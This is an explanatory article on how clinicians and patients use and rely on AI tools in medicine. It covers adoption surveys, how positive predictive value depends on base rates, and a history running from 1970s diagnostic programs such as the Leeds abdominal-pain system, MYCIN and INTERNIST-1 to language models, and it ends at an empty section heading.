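# How doctors and patients rely on AI tools in clinical medicine

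## The kinds of AI tool used in medicine and how their accuracy is stated

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools in clinical medicine read scans, estimate how likely a patient is to get worse, answer medical questions, write up consultations and, in a few places, make a decision with no doctor involved. Most users are clinicians, meaning anyone who diagnoses or treats patients, including doctors, nurses and clinical officers. Most of the tools are decision support, which is software that gives a clinician or patient advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular case. Computer programs have advised clinicians since the 1970s. Many of the newest tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language, like those behind chatbots.

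A tool's effect on patients depends on its accuracy and on how people respond to its output. A doctor can follow a warning, check it against the chart or dismiss it, and a patient can follow, check or ignore a chatbot's advice.

### Where the tools enter a patient's care

A hypothetical 60-year-old man with diabetes wakes with a fever, a cough and chest pain. He describes his symptoms to a chatbot, which advises him to go to hospital. He has a chest scan there, and software that sorts scans by urgency moves his up the queue for a radiologist, the doctor who interprets them. When the radiologist opens the scan, another program has already marked a shadow on the left lung.

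A hospital admits a man with diabetes and weak kidneys for pneumonia. Overnight, a program in the electronic health record (EHR) combines his pulse, temperature and blood results into a risk score and alerts his nurse that he may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor on duty is unsure which antibiotic suits a patient with weak kidneys and types the question into an LLM built for clinicians. At his follow-up visit, a microphone picks up the conversation and software drafts the visit note. A month later, a camera photographs the back of his eyes, and a program determines, without a doctor looking at the pictures, whether diabetes has damaged them enough for him to need a specialist.

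Few patients would meet all of these in one illness, but clinics and hospitals already use every one of them.

### From drafting a note to deciding alone

Doctors have taken up AI quickly. The American Medical Association (AMA), a large US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of those who answered the question used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's news story, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), gives a more widely quoted "use rate" of 81%, which also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

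*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of US physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI every day. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses in the company's 2026 survey said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, every day. Both companies sell AI products to clinicians, and their samples may lean towards enthusiasts.

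A daily user might be doing anything from tidying up a letter to asking for a diagnosis, so the overall figures need breaking down by type of tool. This section starts with the tools that leave the most for a person to do and ends with those that leave nothing.

AI scribes draft the visit note but give no advice about the illness. The clinician examines the patient, makes the decisions, then corrects and signs the draft, though a mistake the clinician misses can mislead the next reader. Emory University's *Study* (2026) reports that 62% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic health record (EHR) system, had adopted scribes by 2025. Adoption among clinicians has been lower. Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 21% of whom had adopted a scribe, according to HealthDay's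 *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026). Only 32% of those adopters, or about 7% of all the clinicians in the study, used it in more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. In the AMA's survey, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts and visit notes, a slightly broader category.

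A clinician using a question-answering LLM still chooses when to ask and what to do with the answer, but the answer can affect treatment. This use has grown fastest. The AMA found that the share of physicians who use AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and that 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

The largest study of actual behaviour covers one product, OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in October 2026. They counted 703,265 monthly users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, and about 271 million questions over that period. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of these questions concerned clinical decisions and 13.9% diagnosis. The Nonalgorithmic blog post *When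 the answer will be there* (2026) notes the study's finding that physicians less than ten years out of medical school used the platform most relative to their numbers. It also notes that 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the asker's own field, with emergency medicine highest. A doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field is probably less able to spot a wrong answer. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which matters less for a count of users than it would for a claim about quality.

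An alert appears in the EHR whether or not anyone asked for it. The software determines its timing and subject, and the clinician decides whether to act on it. The best figures on this kind of tool date from 2024 and count hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into the EHR, meaning software that sorts patients into classes or gives each a risk score. Around nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Hospitals in a larger system had it far more often than independent ones (86% against 37%). Nurses and doctors in hospitals with predictive AI may get the alerts without having chosen to use AI, so surveys that ask clinicians about their own use probably miss many of them.

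Some AI tools influence diagnosis by acting as a second reader of scans. The radiologist still reads the image and writes the report, but the program's marks affect where they look. Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) surveys the head of every radiology department and cancer centre. Its 2025 census, published in June 2026, found that 75% of radiology departments used AI and 58% used it to pick out features on scans. Cancer doctors delegate rather more of the work to AI. In 81% of UK cancer centres, it outlines tumours and organs to guide radiotherapy, and an oncologist checks the outlines.

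As with scribes, a department may own AI software that many of its radiologists seldom use. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of 215 US breast-imaging specialists said they had implemented AI for cancer detection. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* reports that 57% of 708 radiologists surveyed across 50 countries in 2025 did not use AI routinely.

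Sorting software sets the order in which scans are read, which clinicians used to do themselves. A radiologist still reads every scan, but if the program ranks a scan showing a brain bleed as routine, it waits for an hour without anyone having decided that it should. The AMA's published results don't give a separate share for this kind of tool.

Patients who use a chatbot at home make every decision without a clinician, including whether to wait, take a tablet or go to hospital. They usually lack the training to notice when the chatbot's advice is wrong.

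The most autonomous tools make a decision without any human reviewing the case. The first such device the FDA authorised was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA approves landmark AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* quotes the FDA as saying that the device gives a screening decision "without the need for a clinician to also interpret the image". A chain of drug-treatment clinics in southern California uses AI eye exams of this type with no doctor present, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge*.

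Those devices answer one narrow question about one kind of photograph, but in a Utah pilot with the company Doctronic, a chatbot renews patients' prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off, which no other US state had allowed before. The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). State and federal law do not strictly allow a program to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Surveys of clinicians cannot measure the use of tools like these, because they are designed to work without one.

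### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Makers of a tool that flags patients usually describe its accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. A clinician looking at a flag needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on both the tool and the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients the tool is used on.

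Suppose a hospital runs a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom are ill. The tool flags 16 of the 20 ill patients. It also flags 10% of the 980 who are well, which is another 98 people. Of the 114 flags, 16 are correct, or 14%. If 20% of the 1,000 patients were ill instead, two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

| Among 1,000 patients | 2% are ill | 20% are ill |
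|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 20 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Ill and missed | 4 | 40 |
| Well but flagged | 98 | 80 |
| All flags | 114 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 67% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A nurse sees about six false alarms for every true one in the first group, and one false alarm for every two true ones in the second. A nurse who learned to doubt the tool while working with the first group would be wrong to doubt it as much with the second. Patients the tool doesn't flag are also more likely to be ill in the second group, where about 1 in 19 is ill, compared with about 1 in 220 in the first.

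The makers of AEYE-DS, an autonomous program that screens for diabetic retinopathy with a handheld camera, reported a sensitivity of 92% to 93% and a specificity of 89% to 94% from two trials, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. If one in ten of the people screened had the disease (an assumed figure), the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease, would be 48% at the lower ends of those ranges and 63% at the upper ends. Roughly a third to a half of the people referred to a specialist would therefore not need to go. That may be acceptable in screening, where a needless referral means an extra appointment and a missed case can lead to loss of sight, but it would be much less acceptable if a flag led straight to surgery.

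A single figure for accuracy can mislead. In the group where 2% are ill, the example tool is right about 898 patients in 1,000. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 980, but it would miss all 20 patients who are ill.

A tool's sensitivity and specificity can change after it is built. Most of these tools compute a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the score becomes a flag. A lower cut-off catches more people who are ill but also flags more who are well. The same cut-off may also give different results at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the maker's trials, which is a reason to test the tool locally. Of the US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 71% reported in an American Hospital Association survey, analysed by Chang and colleagues, that they had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and another 11% that they had checked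 some.

### The tool's accuracy, the clinician's accuracy and the patient's health

The worked example describes only the tool by itself. How accurate clinicians are when they use the tool and how patients fare afterwards matter at least as much, and people often take the tool's own accuracy as evidence of both.

AI tools now get very high scores on medical tests. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence got every question right on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Unlike patients, exam questions supply the relevant facts and list the right answer among the options. AI has also done well in tests closer to practice. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's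 o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, recommending tests and managing cases. That model dates from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since.

An accurate AI tool does not reliably make a doctor's decisions more accurate. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice and found that decisions improved only some of the time. Experienced clinicians may gain less than beginners, though results differ between studies. Clinicians can also trust a tool's suggestions more when it gives reasons for them, even if the suggestions are wrong.

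A tool's sensitivity does not show how much it improves patients' health, which also depends on whether doctors act on its flags and whether treatment works. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 16 of the 20 who are ill, a sensitivity of 80%. To use some invented numbers, if doctors act on half of all flags, true and false alike, and prompt treatment saves one in four of the ill patients who get it, then doctors treat 8 ill patients and save 2. They also order tests or drugs for 49 people who are not ill. If doctors would have spotted most of the 8 ill patients anyway, the tool's own contribution is even smaller.

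To measure that last step, researchers have to compare patients treated with the tool against similar patients treated without it, and they have rarely done so before a device reaches the market. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Critical Care group reviewed 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation. Only three had been tested for whether they improve patients' health, fewer than the team had expected. Some of the other devices may well help patients, but a hospital that buys one will usually know its sensitivity and specificity without knowing whether it improves patients' health.

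## How decision programs entered medicine, from the 1970s to language models

Since the early 1970s, programs that help with diagnosis and treatment have required very different amounts of effort from their users. Doctors in Leeds had to fill in a form, users of a Stanford program had to answer questions at a terminal for up to an hour, and a doctor using a chatbot only has to type a sentence. Whether clinicians used a program often depended more on this effort than on the program's accuracy.

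### A form for abdominal pain

Sudden abdominal pain is a common emergency and hard to diagnose. Surgeons risk a burst appendix if they wait too long and will remove healthy ones if they operate too readily. In 1971 Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds began testing a program to help. The doctor examined the patient and recorded the findings on a form, and the computer used them to produce a list of possible diagnoses, each with a probability. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version ran on a machine weighing 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes per case. Doctors needed no computing skill and were free to ignore the result. De Dombal's team compared the program to a stethoscope, which adds to what a doctor can hear but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

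The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It started from how common each disease had been among earlier patients, then adjusted for how often each of the new patient's findings occurred in each disease. For two possible diagnoses, A and B, the calculation is:

odds of A over B = (past cases of A ÷ past cases of B) × (frequency of finding 1 in A ÷ its frequency in B) × (frequency of finding 2 in A ÷ its frequency in B) × …

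Among the patients in the 1971 test, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, which mostly meant that no cause was ever found. If these patients are used as the past cases, the odds of appendicitis over non-specific pain start at 85 to 149, or 0.57 to 1. If a new patient has one finding that is 4 times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, and another that is 3.5 times as common (both ratios are invented), the odds rise to 0.57 × 4 × 3.5, or about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The real program compared seven groups of diseases and used many more findings.

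Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among patients with the same disease, having one finding doesn't make another more likely. Nausea and vomiting tend to occur together, so a program that uses a ratio for each will count much of the same evidence twice and overstate the certainty of its diagnosis. The frequencies also came from a particular group of patients in one place. Wong and colleagues recount that the program's accuracy dropped significantly when doctors tried it in Copenhagen. Later versions drew on patients from several countries.

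In the 1971 test, de Dombal's team ran the program on 304 patients and hid its output from the doctors treating them. Its top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%. The program's accuracy depended partly on doctors, because registrars, who are fairly experienced, supplied the findings it used. The test also didn't show what a doctor would do after seeing the program's diagnosis.

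*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a much bigger study, covered 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals and compared periods before and after the program arrived. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, had the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, though a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

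Those gains came from a package of changes. Along with the computer, the hospitals introduced a structured form listing the questions to ask every patient, and some doctors also received feedback on how often they had been right. Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects by dividing 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups that used different parts of the package.

| What the doctors had | Correct first diagnoses |
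|---|---|
| None of it (the earlier period) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or higher at every hospital |

The form alone added 11 percentage points and the computer another 8. Adams and colleagues estimated in their statistical analysis that the two contributed about equally. Wong and colleagues point out that doctors with the form and feedback, but no computer, did nearly as well as those with all three. They conclude that better data collection and other changes in how doctors worked mattered more than the computer's advice. They also describe the study as one of the first randomised trials of decision support, but Adams and colleagues reported only that they had divided the doctors into groups. The computer's advice probably did help, but a hospital could have had more than half of the improvement from printed forms alone, at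 little cost.

Many doctors never became regular users. During the study, doctors completed forms for 77% of patients, and when they wanted the computer's opinion, a research assistant often ran the machine for them. Almost a third of the doctors who answered a survey afterwards complained that the system took too long when they were busy. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987, but a year later only two still used it routinely (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*).

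By then the program's accuracy was also in doubt. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a program of this type on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, while the clinicians were right in 65%. A separate review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the system, but attributed the improvement to the forms and feedback and advised researchers to work on those.

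At another Scottish centre the program was at first more accurate than all the clinicians, but over 15 years its accuracy fell from 78% to 55%. Part of the reason may be how doctors used it. Susan Clamp, who worked on the original project and is one of Wong's co-authors, recalls that users gradually stopped entering the obvious cases, which left the program with the difficult ones. Adams and colleagues had seen a mild version of this in the 1980s. The program was right in 68% of the cases that doctors entered, and would have been right in over 70% if they had included the ones they skipped as obvious. A tool's measured accuracy can therefore fall because users stop entering easy cases, even if the software and the patients stay the same.

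### An hour of questions from MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and others built MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to work out which bacteria were probably causing a severe infection and to recommend antibiotics and doses. Its several hundred if-then rules encoded specialists' knowledge. A simplified version that programmers still use for teaching includes roughly this rule: if the bacteria came from the patient's blood, are rod-shaped and are Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence, of strength 0.4, that the bacteria are *Pseudomonas*.

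MYCIN used backward chaining, which means starting from a conclusion and searching for the evidence needed to support it. To identify the bacteria, the program looked up every rule that ended in an identification and checked the conditions of each in turn. If a condition had not yet been established, it looked for other rules that could establish it, and if it found none, it prompted the doctor for the information. The doctor could ask why a question mattered or how the program had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN would display the rules it was using.

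The 0.4 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). A rule passes on its own strength multiplied by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the burns are serious, and certain of the rest, the rule supports *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. When two rules with strengths x and y both support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them like this:

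combined certainty = x + y − (x × y)

A second rule with a strength of 0.5 would raise the total from 0.32 to 0.66. Further supporting evidence always raises the total, but never past 1. The result looks like a probability but isn't one, and some observers thought the team should have used ordinary probability theory, as de Dombal had. MYCIN's developers replied that they would then have had to either make unrealistic assumptions about independence or ask experts for an unworkable number of estimates.

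MYCIN was hard to evaluate because infection specialists disagree with one another. In an earlier evaluation, experts had approved of about 75% of its advice, and its developers began to wonder whether any prescriber could do better. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore had MYCIN and nine human prescribers choose drugs for ten patients with meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated the choices without knowing who had made them or that a program was involved. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

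Eight judges rated each prescriber on ten patients, so each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by two. Yu and colleagues had good evidence that the program could prescribe about as well as specialists, at least for meningitis, but not that it was better. They had no evidence about how doctors would respond to its advice.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Some observers worried about who would be responsible for a wrong answer, but the practical obstacles alone were enough to keep it out. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken half an hour or an hour. The team considered linking the computers but lacked the money.

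MYCIN's methods spread more widely than the program did. In a later commentary, Wyatt credits MYCIN's developers with starting a wave of experiments with "expert systems" (programs built from specialists' rules) by publishing what they had learned and sharing the software without its medical rules.

### INTERNIST-1 and the end of the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1 had a far wider scope. Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh famous for solving difficult cases, wanted a program that could diagnose anything in general internal medicine, including several diseases in the same patient. He worked with the computer scientist Harry Pople and with Randolph Miller, who joined as a medical student. By 1982 they had spent 15 person-years building profiles of more than 500 diseases from the medical literature (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic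 Consultant for General Internal Medicine*). A doctor had to describe the patient by choosing from about 3,550 standard findings.

The program scored each disease with three kinds of rating. "Evoking strength" expresses how strongly a finding points to the disease. "Frequency" is how often patients with the disease have the finding. "Import" is how much a finding needs explaining whatever the disease, so a doctor can disregard one rated 1 but has to account for one rated 5. The ratings became points on a scale that rises steeply:

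| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a disease explains two of a patient's findings, with evoking strengths of 4 and 3, and so gets 60 points. It loses 15 because the patient lacks a finding that most people with the disease have (frequency 4), and 10 because it fails to explain a finding of medium importance (import 3), which leaves 35. A disease also gained points if it was linked to one the program had already diagnosed.

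INTERNIST-1 then compared the leading disease with its competitors, which were diseases that explained much the same findings and so were unlikely to be present as well. It settled on the leading disease only if that disease scored at least 90 points higher than its nearest competitor. Otherwise it asked questions to confirm the leading disease, rule out competitors or distinguish between a few diseases with close scores, depending on how many competitors there were. After settling on one disease, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and repeated the process with the rest.

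Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Of the patients' 43 major diagnoses, the program got 25 right, the treating doctors got 28, and the experts whom the hospital had invited to discuss the cases got 35. The program made 5 firm diagnoses that were wrong, compared with 8 by the treating doctors and 11 by the experts.

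The comparison favoured the program in one respect, because Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases and excluded the 23 in which a major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge base. That is a reasonable way to test the program's reasoning, but a doctor with a real patient can't know beforehand whether the knowledge base includes the disease. INTERNIST-1 also could not reason about anatomy. It couldn't determine whether a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver was pressing on one patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in someone who had pancreatitis. It could not follow the course of an illness over time or explain its conclusions properly. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for use on patients.

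INTERNIST-1 would have been hard to fit into a doctor's working day. A typical analysis took 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010). Only people with an account on a particular research computer at Stanford could run the program.

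Miller came to think it was wrong to have a baffled doctor hand over the case and wait for the program's diagnosis, an approach he called the "Greek Oracle" model. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that developers' attachment to such an ambitious model had helped keep diagnostic programs out of general use, and they criticised their own earlier attitudes too. As Miller later put it, doctors facing a hard case rarely lose all their ability to diagnose. They may need only a reminder of what else causes a particular pair of symptoms, or a check on a diagnosis they already favour, but a program built on the oracle model makes them go through the whole diagnostic process.

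His team rebuilt the project as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on an ordinary personal computer and used the same disease profiles. A doctor could look up which findings best confirm a suspected disease. Entering a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count brought up 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were missing and what to check next. Most of these tasks took a few seconds to a few minutes. Doctors could still run a full consultation in the old style.

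DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital released in 1986, gives the doctor a similar role. It takes a list of findings and returns ranked diagnoses, with common diseases separated from rare ones, and suggests further findings to look for. The doctor has to recognise the correct diagnosis in the list. In one test on 103 consecutive patients, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis for 73% of them, at an average position of about eleventh. Anyone who considers only the top suggestion will therefore miss many correct diagnoses that appear further down.

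A commercial publisher sold QMR from about 1989 until the early 2000s. DXplain is still available by subscription and has been most successful as a teaching tool. Both programs saved doctors time, but doctors still have to suspect a gap in their own thinking before they open a reference tool, and many of those most likely to be wrong may be sure they are right. Alerts that appear unrequested in the health record avoid this problem but create others, which a later section covers.

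### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection for mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer, took less work to use than any of these programs. Radiologists didn't have to type in any findings. They read the images as usual, then displayed the software's marks and looked again at the marked areas. The FDA approved the first product in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, soon began to pay extra for mammograms read with such software. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

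Large studies of the software came after facilities had bought it. Joshua Fenton and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Radiologists were still getting used to the software, so its defenders could hope that practice and newer versions would improve the results.

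Constance Lehman and colleagues tested that hope in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015, using 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without. Neither study assigned women or radiologists to the software at random, but together they covered more than a million mammograms and found no clear benefit.

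Base rates explain some of the disappointment. If four or five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software puts one false mark on each woman's images, a radiologist must dismiss about 1,000 false marks to benefit from a handful of true ones, many of which will fall on cancers the radiologist has already seen. Radiologists who learn to dismiss the marks will sometimes dismiss one that shows a real cancer, while those who take every mark seriously will call back many healthy women. The discussion of the doctor's final say covers newer software, which later trials tested in a different role.

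### Watson for Oncology and networks that read images

In the 2010s, IBM returned to something close to the oracle model of decision programs. After its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company used the name and some of the technology in medical products. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained Watson for Oncology to suggest treatments. Doctors elsewhere entered the details of a patient's cancer, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those it advised against.

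Researchers mostly tested Watson by measuring how often it agreed with doctors. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that in 93% of 638 breast-cancer cases, the choice of a panel of cancer specialists in Bangalore was among the treatments Watson recommended or listed for consideration. Agreement is a poor measure of usefulness, because if the program agrees with the panel, the patient gets the treatment she would have had anyway, and if they differ, the agreement rate doesn't show which was right. High agreement might still be useful to a hospital without such a panel, but that hospital needs evidence that its own doctors choose better treatments with the program than without it.

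The business failed even though IBM had invested billions of dollars in its Watson-based medical tools as a whole, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Reiter (2024). Drawing on a retrospective by the journalist Eliza Strickland, he blames the failure on tools that fit poorly with how doctors worked and didn't address their most pressing problems. MYCIN, a research project, had also fit poorly with how doctors worked. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

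Neural networks that read images were meanwhile making better progress. These programs learn from labelled examples, so nobody writes rules or disease profiles for them. During training, the program guesses what a picture shows, compares the guess with a doctor's label and adjusts millions of internal numbers to make the next guess a little better. Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google (2016) trained a network on about 128,000 photographs of the back of the eye. In each of two sets of new photographs, it detected diabetic eye disease with a sensitivity and a specificity both above 90%.

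The network spares clinicians the data entry that burdened MYCIN's users, because the image is already digital. It gives a score or a mark, but not the chain of rules that MYCIN could display. Clinicians can look at the image themselves, but if they see nothing wrong, they have little to help them decide whether the network has detected something subtle or made a mistake.

Automatic image reading also depends on usable images. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use Google's eye-screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because the rooms weren't dark enough. Some patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to another clinic, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye.

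According to a 2022 *BMJ* article cited by Reiter, researchers developed hundreds of covid-related AI models, but very few reached clinics and none came into wide use. Radiology departments have been more receptive to AI over the longer run. The devices that screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor were developed from networks like Gulshan's.

### Questions in ordinary language

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and doctors could try it the same day without asking their hospital to buy or install anything. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Further training then makes it better at answering questions. The doctor describes the patient in ordinary words or pastes in the notes, rather than choosing from a list of 3,550 permitted findings, and gets an answer within seconds.

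That removes the main obstacle the early programs faced. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 were impractical to use on a busy ward, whereas large numbers of clinicians now use OpenEvidence. The same software can also serve either of the roles that Miller distinguished. One doctor may ask it for the most common causes of a symptom, as with QMR, while another may paste in a whole case and wait for the diagnosis. The "Greek Oracle" failed partly because consulting it took more than an hour. Now that doctors can get an answer quickly, they have less reason to start working through a case themselves.

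LLMs contained far more knowledge than the older programs from the beginning, but they were not better at every task. In a small comparison in 2025, the developers of DXplain, a diagnostic program from the 1980s, found that it tended to outperform two leading LLMs on difficult, previously unpublished cases. The developers had an obvious interest in the result, and those LLMs are now well out of date, but DXplain was still competitive at diagnosis, the one job it was built for.

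The methods of testing have changed less than the software. Researchers tested INTERNIST-1 on published cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written down what seemed relevant. Many tests of LLMs also supply facts that someone has already gathered. De Dombal's program lost much of its advantage when the findings came from junior doctors instead of registrars, and an LLM that depends on a hurried doctor's summary could have the same problem. Doctors may also ask an LLM mainly their harder questions, as the Scottish users did with their program, which would make it less accurate in practice than its test scores suggest.

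Explanations have become more fluent and harder to check. When a doctor asked MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion, the program displayed the rules it had used, so a specialist could find a faulty one. An LLM writes its explanation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by generating likely text. The explanation may be medically sound but misleading about how the model reached the answer. Many products now link their statements to published articles, so doctors can check the facts by reading the sources.

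LLMs also don't require doctors to fill in a form. At Leeds, junior doctors had to ask every patient the same questions before the computer would produce a result, and this routine accounted for at least half of the improvement in diagnosis. A chatbot will usually respond to whatever it receives. If a doctor never asked where the pain began, the chatbot may prompt for that detail, but it may also give a confident answer without it.

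## What it means to rely on a tool, and how reliance is measured

Reliance means letting a tool's output change or settle what one decides. A chatbot's answer affects the patient only if the doctor relies on it. She may copy it into the notes, compare it with her own view or forget it a minute later. Counts of users or questions don't distinguish between these cases.

Appropriate reliance on a tool means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, define appropriate reliance the same way in their work at Geneva University Hospitals. They argue that the main problem in putting clinical AI to use is now less its accuracy than whether people rely on it at the right moments.

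### Trust, use and agreement

Trust is a belief that a tool is dependable, while reliance is a behavior. A doctor who distrusts a sepsis alert may still give antibiotics because she has no time to investigate and fears missing a case. Another doctor may trust the same software but overrule it for a patient whose fast pulse has an obvious cause. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

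Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. A hospital that asks staff whether they trust a tool will therefore learn only a little about what they do with its output.

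Using a tool doesn't always mean relying on it. A radiologist who displays a program's marks but dismisses every one is using the program without relying on it. The American Medical Association's figure of 72% of physicians measures use rather than reliance.

Agreement means only that two answers match. Watson for Oncology's 93% agreement with the Bangalore panel would have been just as high if no doctor had ever looked at Watson's output.

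### Borderline cases

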